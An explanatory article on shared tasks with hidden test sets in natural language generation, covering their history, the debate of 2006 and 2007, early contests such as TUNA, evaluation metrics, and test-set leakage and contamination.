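# Shared Tasks with Hidden Test Sets in Natural Language Generation: What They Measure and Where They Fail

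## What a shared task is and how one runs

In a shared task, several teams solve the same published problem, and the organisers score every team on the same test data by the same procedure. The format is common in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. People also call these comparisons challenges, benchmarks or evaluation campaigns, and *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) uses "shared task" for all of them. A shared task takes away the choice of test and rival methods that researchers usually have when they propose a method in an ordinary paper.

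Most shared tasks have the same parts. The organisers write a task description that specifies the input, the desired output and the rules. They release training data, which teams use to build their systems, and a smaller set of development data, which teams use to check their systems before submitting. They keep back a hidden test set, which is test material, or the reference answers to it, that participants do not see until submissions close, or never see. During a submission window of days or weeks, each team makes one or more submissions, each of which is a set of system outputs or a runnable system. The organisers then evaluate the submissions and publish a leaderboard, which ranks the systems by score. Afterwards, the teams write system papers about what they built, and the organisers write an overview paper that compares the entries.

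Outsiders mostly see the leaderboard. UniAgent's *Agent in the Loop*, a shared task proposed for 2027, treats the papers as the main scientific contribution, since a ranking cannot show why one approach did better than another or that a system in the lower half had a promising idea. It cites Donna Harman, who in 1992 described the first Text Retrieval Conference as "a friendly evaluation forum" meant to compare many techniques, not to prove any one system superior.

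### What counts as generation

In its narrow sense, natural language generation (NLG) means turning input that is not text into text, such as weather readings into a forecast or football match statistics into a report. Researchers call this data-to-text. In its broad sense, NLG covers any system that produces prose, whatever its input, so it includes summarisation and machine translation.

The field's shared tasks allow for both the narrow and the broad sense of NLG. GenChal's *Call for new Shared Task proposals* for the 2023 round invited tasks in "core NLG" and in any other area that produces language, such as translation and summarisation. The call for papers for the field's main conference, ACL's *INLG 2026*, covers data-to-text, concept-to-text, text-to-text and vision-to-text work. The broad sense is the useful one for studying shared tasks, because translations and weather reports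 are hard to mark for the same reason. Many different texts would be equally good, and no answer key can list them all.

### One campaign from start to finish

In an invented example, three researchers announce a task in January: given a database record about a restaurant, a system must write a sentence or two that tells a customer everything in the record and nothing else. (The E2E challenge, a real contest on the same subject, ran in 2017.) The organisers have 6,500 such records and have paid writers to describe each restaurant. These descriptions are the reference texts, against which the organisers will compare the systems' outputs. In February they publish 5,000 records with their descriptions as training data and another 500 as development data. They keep the last 1,000 private.

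Teams register through the spring. Several train an open model on the 5,000 pairs, one writes sentence templates by hand, and a few send each record to a commercial language model with a long prompt. (Some organisers set up constrained tracks, which limit the models or data, to make such different entries easier to compare.) In May, a dry run on the development records reveals that one team's file has its lines in the wrong order.

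On 1 June the organisers release the 1,000 test records without their descriptions, and teams have until 7 June to submit their outputs. Twenty teams take part. Each may make up to three submissions and must name one as primary; the primary submission determines the team's ranking. The teams make 47 submissions in total, or 47,000 short texts. Some organisers do not release even the records. *Agent in the Loop* requires teams to submit working software, which the TIRA platform will run offline so that no participant handles the test data.

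An automatic metric, a program that scores generated text, can score the 47,000 texts in minutes. Human evaluation, in which people score or rank outputs under a written protocol, is much slower. With three raters per text and half a minute per reading, rating them all would take 1,175 hours. The organisers therefore draw 100 of the test records at random and keep only the primary submissions. They add the writers' own descriptions as if a twenty-first team had submitted them, which gives 2,100 texts and a little over 52 hours of reading. Each rater sees a record and one text, without knowing who or what wrote the text, and scores it from 1 to 5 for accuracy and again for fluency.

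In July every team receives its scores and has a week to object. One team notices that eleven reference texts praise a children's menu that is not in the records. The organisers correct the references and run the metric again. They then publish the leaderboard, with one column for the metric and one for the raters. The system ranked first by the metric is ranked fourth by the raters. At a workshop in the autumn, seventeen teams present system papers and the organisers present their overview.

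*Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) divides a typical campaign into a training phase, a dry run, an evaluation phase and an adjudication phase, which corresponds to the week of objections in the example. The paper also describes gaps in reporting like the one left by the three teams that wrote nothing. Teams that fear a low ranking sometimes withdraw, and those that stay tend to describe what worked and leave out what failed, so other groups may try the same failing approach.

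### Four ways to score a text

The oldest automatic metrics count words that the output shares with a reference text. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, is the best known. Take the reference "The Anchor is a cheap Italian pub near the river" and a system that wrote "The Anchor is a cheap pub by the river". Eight of the system's nine words also occur in the reference. So do five of its eight two-word sequences, three of its seven three-word sequences and two of its six four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root (about 0.53) and applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference:

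BLEU = e^(1 − 10/9) × (8/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

On a real test set, the program adds up the counts over all the texts before computing the fractions. ROUGE, its counterpart in summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

The system in this example left out the fact that the food is Italian and still scored 0.47. A system that wrote "An inexpensive Italian pub, the Anchor sits beside the river" would get every fact right but score zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting several references for each input. BLEU allows this because, as Church and Hestness (2019) point out in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, it makes no sense to assume that a sentence has one correct translation.

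Metrics built on trained models address the same weakness differently. BERTScore uses a pre-trained language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and matches words whose numbers are close together, so "inexpensive" gets credit for matching "cheap". For other metrics of this kind, developers collect thousands of texts that people have scored and train a model to predict the score of a new one.

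A language-model judge needs no reference texts or past ratings. The organisers give a large language model the record, the generated text and an instruction such as "rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully the text reports the record", and save its answer. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) explains that this method has spread because current models often write as well as the people who produce reference texts, or better, which makes resemblance to a human text a poor guide to quality. He says that the judges work well in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers never check which is true of their own.

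Scoring programs are meant to approximate human ratings, which have their own problems. Rating scales worked tolerably when systems made obvious mistakes. Reiter thinks they work less well on fluent text with factual errors, especially when the raters are crowdworkers, who may use a chatbot to do the job. More evaluators now ask knowledgeable readers to mark each error instead.

### Three formats that look similar

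The 2021 essay *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, one or more metrics and a way to combine the results. When a benchmark is static and public, anyone may download the data and metrics, and nobody runs it as an event. An always-open leaderboard keeps the answers on a server and accepts entries year round. A live preference arena has no fixed test set. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the operator turns the votes into a ranking. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, made this format familiar.

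| Format | Who runs the system | What is hidden | How often one may submit | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task | The team, or the organisers if teams hand in software | Test inputs until the window opens; reference texts until it closes, or for good | A few times, with one primary submission | On a published date |
| Static public benchmark | Whoever reports the score | Nothing | No submission; any number of private runs | Never; people lose interest |
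| Always-open leaderboard | The team or the host | Usually the answers | No overall limit, perhaps a daily one | When the host shuts it |
| Live preference arena | The operator | Which model wrote which reply, until the vote | No fixed entries; votes keep coming in | No set date |

Once organisers publish the test set of a finished shared task, it becomes a static benchmark on which researchers who never took part can test new systems. Parra Escartín and colleagues count this later use among the benefits of shared tasks. Static benchmarks can quickly become too easy, though. Models passed human performance on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, two collections of language-understanding problems with open leaderboards, within about a year of release. That took more than fifteen years on older benchmarks such as the Switchboard speech recordings.

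### Where the format came from

The method is older than its use in NLP. *TREC*, a 2007 article in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts how Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, tested rival ways of indexing documents in the 1960s on one fixed collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Church and Hestness credit Charles Wayne, an official at DARPA, the US agency that funds defence research, with reviving support for language research in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. From 1987 DARPA and the standards institute NIST ran comparisons of speech recognisers that count as the first shared tasks in NLP. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a large collection on which to test text search, and the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992. TREC's assessors could not read up to a million documents for each query, so they read only a pool,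 usually the top 100 documents from each participating system, and treated the rest as irrelevant. By 2007 almost 300 groups from more than 20 countries had taken part. SENSEVAL, now SemEval, began in 1998 with contests on word meaning, and the Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) began running its own shared tasks in 1999.

Shared tasks in text generation follow TREC in having people judge outputs after the systems have produced them, but they cannot reuse those judgments as TREC does. A judgment that a document answers a query stays valid for every later search engine that finds the document, so a TREC collection can score systems that did not exist when the assessors made their judgments. A rating of one generated sentence cannot be used to score the next system's sentence. Organisers therefore use reference texts and automatic metrics, which they can reuse, and pay raters again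 for each new campaign.

Generation researchers adopted shared tasks late. Reiter reports that none of the 25 papers at their 1990 conference contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Researchers debated in 2006 and 2007 whether contests would suit the field, and the first one ran in 2007. Belz and Gatt, who built a public repository of the tasks and their data, record shared-task events in every year since, under the name Generation Challenges. Many of the 37 papers at the 2010 conference were shared-task entries.

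The programme has lately been short. Mille (2025), in *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference*, lists what the session in Hanoi contained in November 2025:

- Human evaluation results, for English and Spanish, of the data-to-text task run by GEM, a benchmark project for generation. The metric results had come out in 2024, so the raters' verdict arrived a year later.
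- A proposal for a new task, Live Commentary Planning and Generation.
- An update on the Long-Form Analogy Evaluation Challenge, which dated from 2024 and was still running.
- An invited talk on ReproNLP, a shared task from outside the series in which teams repeat earlier evaluations to see whether the results hold.

The analogy challenge returned at the 2026 conference in Utrecht, with a deadline of 10 August 2026. In *Analogy Evaluation Challenge*, Bhavya and Noviello ask for programs that take an analogy explaining a computer science concept and its accompanying animation, and predict how highly people rated both. The task involves no generation. The organisers score each program by how closely its ranking matches the human one, and the winner gets $100.

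Much of the work on generation, broadly defined, now takes place elsewhere. At the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), entrants to the *RAG4Reports Shared Task* had to produce long reports from a document collection, under strict rules for supporting the reports' claims. *ELOQUENT CLEF Shared Tasks for Evaluation of Generative Language Model Quality* (2026) included separate tasks on telling human from machine-written text, on how well a model adapts to the culture associated with a language, and on writing and marking quiz questions.

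Nobody seems to have published a full count of recent shared tasks. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100 in NLP between 2014 and 2016, and counted 67 at three large conferences in 2020: 20 at ACL, 20 at EMNLP and 27 at COLING. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a study of how competing teams build their systems, started from the official overviews of 26 editions of shared tasks held between 2023 and 2025 at SemEval, TREC and WMT, the annual machine translation conference. Those overviews led to 527 participant papers, about twenty per edition.

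## The argument over bringing shared tasks to language generation

For two decades after DARPA's speech contests, other fields adopted shared tasks but language generation researchers did not. The debate over whether to do so intensified at two workshops in the summer of 2005, in Birmingham and Aberdeen. A year later, Anja Belz of the University of Brighton and Robert Dale of Macquarie University organized a special session on the question at the field's conference in Sydney. In *Introduction to the INLG'06 Special Session on Sharing Data and Comparative Evaluation*, Belz and Dale (2006) divided their colleagues into bulls, who wanted to put out a task and see what happened, and bears, who wanted researchers to agree on the data and the task first. They placed themselves on opposite sides, signing the introduction as "one bull and one bear".

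Neither side objected to comparing techniques directly, and neither wanted to copy machine translation, where researchers had come to judge progress by a single automatic metric. They disagreed about whether a shared task in generation could avoid the same outcome. Kathleen McKeown, who had been through several evaluation programmes in summarisation, told the session that every such programme starts with disagreement and even hostility, and that the benefits come later.

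### The case for a common test

Belz and Kilgarriff (2006), in *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT*, complained that results in language generation did not accumulate. Each group built systems for its own inputs and readers, so nobody could say whose techniques worked better. Karen Spärck Jones had said much the same about information retrieval in 1981, before that field had TREC. Belz and Kilgarriff listed 17 evaluation efforts in other fields, starting with the message-understanding contests of 1987, and credited such events with fast technical progress and with bringing in new people. They thought generation needed shared tasks too, because the field was shrinking and had drifted away from the rest of NLP. It was shrinking because the best translation and summarisation systems no longer had a separate generation step.

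The record of other fields is weaker evidence for shared tasks than it looks. Belz and Kilgarriff themselves attribute the transformation of machine translation to corpus methods, which learn from large collections of text. Their table dates the US government's translation evaluations to 1994, seven years before BLEU revived them. A field may also start running shared tasks because it is already growing.

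Belz and Kilgarriff also acknowledged failures. A 1994 project on sentence meaning never held its first contest because people with different theories could not agree on what to test. PARSEVAL supplied only a metric for programs that analyse syntax, and when researchers stopped accepting it, there was no committee to replace the metric. Belz and Kilgarriff concluded that a campaign needs an owner, a regular meeting and a simple first task that many people recognise as their own. The hardest question was what the systems should take as input. They proposed using existing pairs, such as weather data and the forecasts that people write from them, which would let each team represent the data internally however it liked.

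Belz and the University of Aberdeen's Ehud Reiter had a different reason for wanting a contest. A study of whether generated texts change what readers do can take more than a year and cost over $100,000, while comparing the same texts with references takes days. The comparison is worth using only if it predicts the study's result, and in generation nobody knew whether it did. Finding out required many systems that do the same job, which the field did not have. In *GENEVAL* (Reiter and Belz, 2006), they proposed a series of shared tasks mainly to obtain such systems. They planned to evaluate every entry in several ways and check which evaluation methods agreed.

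They had already tried this on a small scale with five systems that wrote wind forecasts. BLEU-type metrics compared statistical systems reasonably well, but did worse at comparing a statistical system with one built on hand-written knowledge. GENEVAL was to be larger, with three collections of texts: 3,000 short weather statements, 1,000 paragraph-long summaries of statistics and 200 reports by nurses on babies in intensive care. The organisers would keep back additional reference texts for each collection. Teams would have six months, and could enter a complete system or just one component, because the data would include the intermediate stages between raw numbers and finished prose. To evaluate generated versions of the nurses' reports, the organisers could show them to medical staff, ask what treatment the staff would give and mark the decisions.

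### Eight reasons for caution

Donia Scott of the Open University and Johanna Moore of the University of Edinburgh answered with *An NLG evaluation competition?* (2006), which became the standard statement of the skeptics' position. It gave eight reasons against a contest, under headings such as "All that glitters is not gold" and "Who will pay the piper?".

Three of the eight concern the inputs to systems and their components. Applications start from different material, and people disagree about where generation begins even for a single application. For a stock market report, some would start from raw prices, while others would treat finding the significant events in the prices as a separate job. Limiting the contest to one stage does not help much, even with the obvious choice, surface realisation, which is the last stage and turns a plan for a sentence into words. Some theories require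 the plan to mark which information is new to the reader (linguists call this information structure), and other researchers have no system that could supply such a plan. Scott and Moore also doubted that a shared framework would let people swap components. DARPA's Communicator programme had promised this for dialogue systems but specified only how programs pass messages to each other, not what the messages contain. Scott and Moore wrote that many in the field thought an expensive evaluation of nine systems had taught them virtually nothing about building better ones.

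They argued that a contest needs a gold standard, a right answer to aim at, and that generation has none unless the organisers distort the task. They also argued that people build generators for many jobs, such as drafting letters, captioning diagrams and answering database queries. The main question for each system is whether it suits its job, so comparing systems with different jobs makes little sense. Their objection about metrics came from translation, where for three or four years researchers had been able to claim progress by reporting a higher BLEU score. New work had just shown that BLEU agreed poorly with human judges on which texts were good.

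Scott and Moore also pointed out that the famous evaluation programmes had run on millions of dollars from the US government, and they could not see who would pay for one in generation. Their last reason was a fear that any input the community agreed on would limit the theories researchers could test, and so stifle new ideas. They suggested starting from RAGS, a notation for the data that passes between the components of a generator, and training researchers to run proper experiments with human readers.

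The proposal to use naturally occurring data answers part of this criticism. If teams receive weather readings and return forecasts, they don't have to agree on a linguistic notation. But the result then depends on how well each system analyses weather, and a team with a better theory of sentences may lose to one that knows more about meteorology. The proposal also leaves the objections about gold standards, purposes and metrics unanswered, because a human-written forecast is still only one of many possible forecasts.

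### The Arlington workshop

The US National Science Foundation paid for a two-day meeting on the subject in Arlington, Virginia, in April 2007. *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Dale and White, 2007) collects its fifteen position papers, many of which neither fully support nor fully oppose shared tasks.

Reiter was less enthusiastic about shared tasks than the title of his paper, *Lets try it and see what happens*, suggests. Colleagues in information retrieval had told him that in the 1990s TREC kept academics busy with one kind of search problem, so they paid little attention to methods that suited the web, such as Google's ranking of pages by their links. He therefore wanted one-off contests and thought a yearly event would be a mistake. He also wanted each contest to use several evaluation methods, partly because this would make it harder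 to say who had won.

Kathleen McCoy of the University of Delaware thought the main danger of a contest was its effect on work outside it. In summarisation, she wrote, the automatic scoring favoured systems that copied whole sentences over systems that generated new ones. Reviewers had come to judge all summarisation papers by the contest's metric, even though most participants thought it poor. Barbara Di Eugenio of the University of Illinois at Chicago made the same point about reviewers, and preferred to work on agreeing on measures before agreeing on tasks.

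Others wanted the shared data without the competition. Amanda Stent of Stony Brook University proposed a wiki to which researchers could start adding corpora and tools at once. Marilyn Walker of the University of Sheffield said any such resource should hold many outputs for each input, each with a quality rating from people. In her own example, two judges rated ten versions of a restaurant recommendation from 1 to 5. The versions arranged the same facts differently. One got a 1 from the first judge and a 4 from the second, and another got a 2 and a 5. A collection with a single "correct" recommendation would not have shown how much the ratings varied between versions and between judges.

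Donna Byron, Alexander Koller and three colleagues proposed a task that needs no reference texts. In Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments (GIVE), a person moves through a three-dimensional game world while the system tells them what to do next. Only the person can open doors or pick things up. The system succeeds if the person finishes the task, and the organisers can measure how often and how quickly that happens. Systems read the state of the world from a game server and can use any theory of language internally. GIVE went ahead as a challenge, and it avoids more of Scott and Moore's objections than any of the other plans.

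The discussion at the meeting did not settle the question. *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, the report Dale and White edited that November, describes three anonymous polls on whether a shared task was a good idea. Participants were split about evenly in the morning. Support fell slightly after the sceptics spoke and had returned to its morning level by evening, although some people had changed sides. The meeting's organisers then assumed that the enthusiasts would go ahead anyway, and asked the sceptics to write a checklist that a contest should satisfy. Under the checklist, contest organisers should state what hypothesis they are testing, in what circumstances the task applies, why the reference texts and human judges are suitable, and what trade-offs come with the benefits.

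### The first campaign: picking out a chair

The first shared task followed within five months. It covered referring expression generation, which means describing a thing so that a reader can tell which one is meant. The organisers chose it because researchers already broadly agreed on what it involved. The data came from TUNA, a collection that researchers at Aberdeen had gathered over the web. Volunteers saw one or two marked objects among six others and described the marked ones. Some pictures showed furniture that varied in colour, size and orientation, and others were photographs of people, who might have a beard or wear a suit.

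Systems in the contest received a list of every object's attributes and returned the attributes to mention for the target, without writing any text. Belz, Gatt and colleagues report in *The Attribute Selection for Generation of Referring Expressions Challenge* that six teams entered 22 systems. Reiter had guessed that a contest would need at least six teams to be meaningful.

The main automatic measure was the Dice coefficient, which compares the system's set of attributes with the set that a person used:

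Dice = 2 × (attributes in both sets) / (attributes in the system's set + attributes in the person's set)

Suppose the volunteer wrote "the small red desk". A system that chose only *red* and *desk* scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, and one that chose *red*, *desk* and *facing left* scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67, though either choice might be enough to find the desk.

The organisers also ran an extrinsic evaluation, which measures what people can do with a text, whereas an intrinsic evaluation assesses the text itself, for instance by comparing it with a reference or asking people to rate it. They turned each attribute set into words with a simple converter and asked people to click on the right picture. In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, Belz and Gatt (2008) evaluated 15 of the systems and added a second experiment, in which people read the description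 before asking to see the pictures, so that reading time and identification time could be separated. Each experiment had 30 participants and 2,250 trials.

All 15 systems always chose attributes that singled out the target, so the textbook requirement did not separate them. They differed significantly in how long people took, but not in how many mistakes people made. The measures of likeness to human descriptions correlated strongly with one another, as did reading and identification times, but there were almost no significant correlations between the two groups. Dice had a correlation of 0.12 with reading time and −0.28 with identification time, neither of them significant. In the one significant correlation between likeness and speed, descriptions from systems that scored higher on NIST, a variant of BLEU, actually took longer to read (0.54).

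The system with the highest Dice score (0.77) had the slowest readers, who took 1.8 seconds to read a description and 2.2 seconds to find the picture. With the lowest-scoring system (0.37), readers were the second slowest to find the picture. The system whose readers were fastest at both tasks came eleventh of the 15 on Dice, so a ranking by Dice alone would have put it in the bottom third.

With only 15 systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to count as significant, so a modest link could have gone undetected. The setting was also artificial, with pictures on a screen and wording produced by a converter. However, times from the first experiment correlated well with reading time (0.83) and identification time (0.68) in the second, so the reader tests were not mostly noise. In *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, Gatt and Belz (2008) concluded that comparative evaluations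 in generation should include a test of task performance.

So Scott and Moore were right about the gold standard, even in a small, tidy task. They were also right about purpose, since different systems won depending on whether the aim was to describe things as people do or to help people find them. Human texts are still useful as a check. Viethen and Dale (2007), in *Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, ran three older algorithms on a grid of 16 coloured filing-cabinet drawers and compared the results with 118 human descriptions. One algorithm reproduced 95% of the descriptions that it was built to handle. Another, which gave priority to describing a drawer by its neighbours, reproduced none, and produced "the drawer above the drawer above the drawer above the pink drawer". Comparison with human texts quickly exposes a failure like that, but it is much less help in ranking competent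 systems, which is the purpose of a contest.

The TUNA challenge ran again in 2008 and 2009. A companion task, GREC, used running text, where a writer repeatedly chooses between "Marie Curie", "Curie" and "she". Its data came from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about people, cities, countries and rivers. When the planners at Arlington described the collection, it had 1,078 of these sections, with about 8,000 references marked. A reader test is harder to design for this task because there is no picture to click on, and the planners suggested timing people as they read.

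### Agreeing on an input

The warnings about input were partly correct, but organisers worked around the problem. In TUNA they decided which attributes existed. Viethen, who had helped plan the contest, and Dale, who had helped edit the workshop report, thought the apparent agreement about referring expressions was "illusory" for this reason. In their drawer experiment they had to decide whether being in the corner was a separate attribute or something a system should infer from row and column. They listed it separately because they thought people would notice it, but only 11 of the 27 descriptions of corner drawers used it. A different decision could have changed the algorithms' scores. In the contest, the organisers made such decisions for everyone, which kept the comparison fair but the task artificial. They admitted afterwards that they had perhaps over-simplified the TUNA data.

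Surface realisation, the stage that Scott and Moore had singled out, got its own contest in 2011. Several groups had already tested their programs by removing word order and other information from grammatically analysed *Wall Street Journal* sentences and trying to rebuild the originals. Each group removed a different amount, so their BLEU scores were not comparable. *The First Surface Realisation Shared Task* (Belz, White and colleagues, 2011) describes the two common inputs that the organisers built. The shallow input gave the dictionary form of each word in an unordered tree of grammatical relations. The deep input was closer to a representation of meaning and left out commas and some small words, such as "that" at the start of a clause.

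Five teams entered six systems. BLEU scores on the main test set ranged from 0.24 to 0.89, but the organisers warned against comparing them across the two tracks. One team entered both and scored 0.89 with the shallow input and 0.79 with the deep one. For the human evaluation, linguistics students used sliders to rate 100 sentences for clarity, readability and closeness in meaning to the original. Nobody measured whether readers could use the sentences for a task. The automatic metrics compared outputs only with the newspaper's own sentence. When two teams submitted ranked lists of alternative sentences, the organisers therefore could not tell from the scores which lower-ranked alternatives were good paraphrases and which were errors.

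By 2018 the community had stopped inventing its own input. *The First Multilingual Surface Realisation Shared Task (SR'18)* (Belz, Pitler and colleagues, 2018) reports a contest based on Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammar in the same way across many languages, with ten languages in the shallow track and three in the deep one. Organisers solved the input problem for this one stage by borrowing a standard from people who analyse text. This had the drawback that Scott and Moore had predicted. Neither input of 2011 marked information structure, so a team whose theory depended on it could enter the contest but could not show the theory's value.

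Nothing came of swapping components between systems, but the contests worked without it, using a more modest arrangement than DARPA's. TUNA isolated one component by giving every entry the same converter, and the surface realisation task isolated another by giving every entry the same input.

### Money, narrowing and the missing readers

The fear about money was the most clearly mistaken. The Aberdeen and Brighton groups paid for the TUNA reader test out of existing research grants, and the organisers expected later events to run on volunteer effort and perhaps a small registration fee. But running the tasks on little money affected what they measured. Reader tests were the part of the evaluation that cost money, and the organisers listed them as the largest expense. Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues, in *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue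 systems*, found that very few studies published over ten years had tested a generation component by its effect in a complete system, and suggested cost as the reason.

Whether the contests narrowed research is harder to say, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without them. The organisers took the danger seriously. The 2007 event had an open category, in which people could use the data however they liked, and a track for new evaluation methods, which drew one submission. Later organisers added tasks instead of settling on one, so generation never had a single contest like the summarisation one that worried McCoy. Reiter had wanted one-off events, but the contests became annual, in a community he had put at around 50 people.

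The people who wanted shared resources got much of what they asked for, mostly as a by-product of the contests. Belz and Gatt's repository keeps the inputs, outputs, scoring software and earlier results of finished contests, and also accepts data sets that no contest has used. Walker's condition has been harder to meet. Most collections from these early contests pair each input with a single human text and no rating, because a writer naturally supplies one text and ratings cost extra.

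The question about purpose remains the most awkward of the eight, and it has become more awkward as systems have improved. *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation* (Chen, Same and van Deemter, 2024) starts from an experiment on WebNLG, a data-to-text collection, in which raters could not distinguish the referring expressions of the best neural models of the time from those in the human texts, or from those of a simple rule-based program. Chen and colleagues suspected the rating method, though the result could also mean that a few rules had already solved the task. They proposed giving the participants tasks to do with the texts.

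## What hiding the test set protects against

Results mean little if a system was exposed to the test set beforehand, whether organisers compare its outputs with reference texts or watch readers use the outputs. Organisers hide the test set to guard against this, but they do so in very different ways. It helps to judge each arrangement by what the organisers hide (the inputs, the references or both), from whom, and until when.

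Hiding a test set once meant keeping it from the people on the teams. Most teams now start from a language model that somebody else trained on a large part of the web, and some systems retrieve information while they run. So a test set can reach a system through builders who read it, training data that includes it, or tools that fetch it. It is hidden from a system only if none of this happened before the outputs were final. The same test set can therefore be hidden from one entry in a shared task and not from another.

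### Publishing the inputs

The weakest arrangement in regular use withholds only the references. For its general translation task, WMT (2025) released the source texts on 19 June and collected translations on 3 July, after lengthening the window from one week to two. WMT (2026) planned the same two weeks. Organizers tend to lengthen these windows. For another 2025 task, WMT (2025) added a week, then extended the window to four weeks in total, and finally moved the deadline to 21 July. The 2024 task run by GEM, the benchmark project for generation, gave teams even longer. According to GEM's *Shared Task* (2024), teams had to pre-register to get the inputs. Pre-registration opened on 20 February, and outputs were due on 11 April. About 40 teams pre-registered and nine submitted outputs, so about 30 groups had the test inputs but submitted nothing.

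During the submission window, a team can read all the test inputs. One person could read the English texts in the 2025 translation task (WMT25), about 46,000 words, in an afternoon. The team can change its prompt whenever an output looks wrong, and it could even correct outputs by hand with little risk of being noticed. Systems also exploit the inputs automatically. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that eleven teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system produces many translations of a passage and keeps the one most similar to the rest. That is legitimate because a user could do the same with any text, but a prompt adjusted to these particular texts may not work as well on the next ones.

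Publishing test prompts can also undermine a limit on model size. In WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026), systems summarise documents, answer questions and write open-ended replies. The organisers published the full prompts on 14 July and accepted outputs until 1 August. The final system may have at most 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), but the rules set no limit on data or techniques and allow larger models during development. Read literally, these rules would let a team use a large commercial model to answer the published prompts, then train its small model on those answers. The score would then mostly reflect the large model's ability, although the task is meant to compare ways of building small models.

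Withholding the references still prevents teams from copying them or measuring how close their outputs are to them. GEM's organisers did not write most of their references until after the deadline, so those could not leak beforehand. Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* that they waited to see which languages attracted entries before paying for reference texts. This caused a delay, and the organisers collected the English references hurriedly from crowdworkers. They also asked each team to describe its planned system, additional data and metrics before receiving the inputs, which left a record of the team's intentions.

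When inputs are public, mistakes come to light early. A participant in the instruction task found a fault in the sample data in June. The day after the test release, the organisers had to replace the test file because some English prompts were empty. If they had kept the prompts private, the empty ones might have shown up only as strange scores.

Commercial models weaken this protection because teams that use them, and organisers who include them in the comparison, send every test input to the companies that run them. WMT25's organisers collected translations from GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and others through the companies' interfaces during the submission window. They also had GPT-4.1 rate the human reference translations. Some of the organisers worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were in the comparison. Nothing suggests that anyone misused the texts, but protection against misuse by the companies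 depended on contracts and trust.

### Running the teams' software

A stronger design hides the inputs as well. Teams hand in a program, and the organisers run it on the test data. The TIRA platform works this way, and the group that runs UniAgent used it for a 2019 contest on summarising social media posts and a 2020 contest on writing short descriptions of web pages for search results. For the contest proposed for 2027, the platform will run the teams' agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. The organisers will supply the language models that the agents call.

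When the test set is hidden, a system's builders cannot read the test inputs, and the system cannot search the web for help. The builders can still tune it to the development data, which usually resembles the test data. If the platform returns scores during the contest, they can learn from those too.

Software submission also limits which systems teams can enter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system in WMT25, runs only on Google's servers, so no team could submit it as a program. Organisers have to either exclude such models or arrange access to them, which sends the test inputs out of the sandbox to the company.

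The sandbox does not stop a program from using what its language model learned earlier, and the model may have retained the test from its training data.

### When the model has read the test already

Contamination means that test material, or close copies of it, was in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. When developers collect web pages for training, they pick up benchmark files from the sites that host them, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items. Question-and-answer collections for fine-tuning may contain similar items, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination, so deleting exact copies does not solve the problem.

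A test set that organisers hide only for the length of a contest may protect very little. One of GEM's inputs gives the birth date of Nie Haisheng, 13 October 1964, and his occupation, fighter pilot. The organisers can hide the reference sentence that a person wrote from these two facts. But a model trained on an encyclopedia article about him has already seen both facts, and probably a sentence much like the reference. If it misreads the input, it may still produce the right answer from memory. The contest is supposed to test whether a system can put the given data into words, but a high score may partly reflect what the model learned about astronauts in training.

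A translation model can do well on a public test set by remembering its sentences. FLORES-200, for example, contains the same sentences in hundreds of languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examined how models trained on some of its language pairs translated between pairs they had not seen. The models did moderately well, mainly because they remembered the sentences in the target language. A model that has seen the German version of a sentence can produce it when asked to translate from Swahili, even if it understands little Swahili. Checking only whether a model trained on the tested language pair can therefore miss this kind of contamination.

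Test sets made from public sources carry the same risk even if nobody copies the test set itself. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports suspiciously high BLEU scores on parts of TICO-19, a set of COVID-19 texts that draws on Wikipedia, Wikinews and the medical database PubMed. PubMed material already exists in Spanish, so a system could have trained on both the English texts and their Spanish versions without anyone intending to cheat. The medical conversations in the collection, which were not public, had no such scores. This evidence is suggestive at best, because conversations differ from encyclopedia articles in other ways and the researchers could not establish what any company had trained on.

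Detection methods do not settle such cases. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) tested seven models for contamination and found signs of it in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, a set of paraphrase questions, and 45.5% for MGSM, a set of maths problems. For FLORES, earlier methods that look for overlapping wording had flagged all seven models, while the paper's own method, STAMP, flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs. These figures count different things, so both could be right if every model had memorised FLORES in a few languages, but they give very different impressions of how widespread contamination is.

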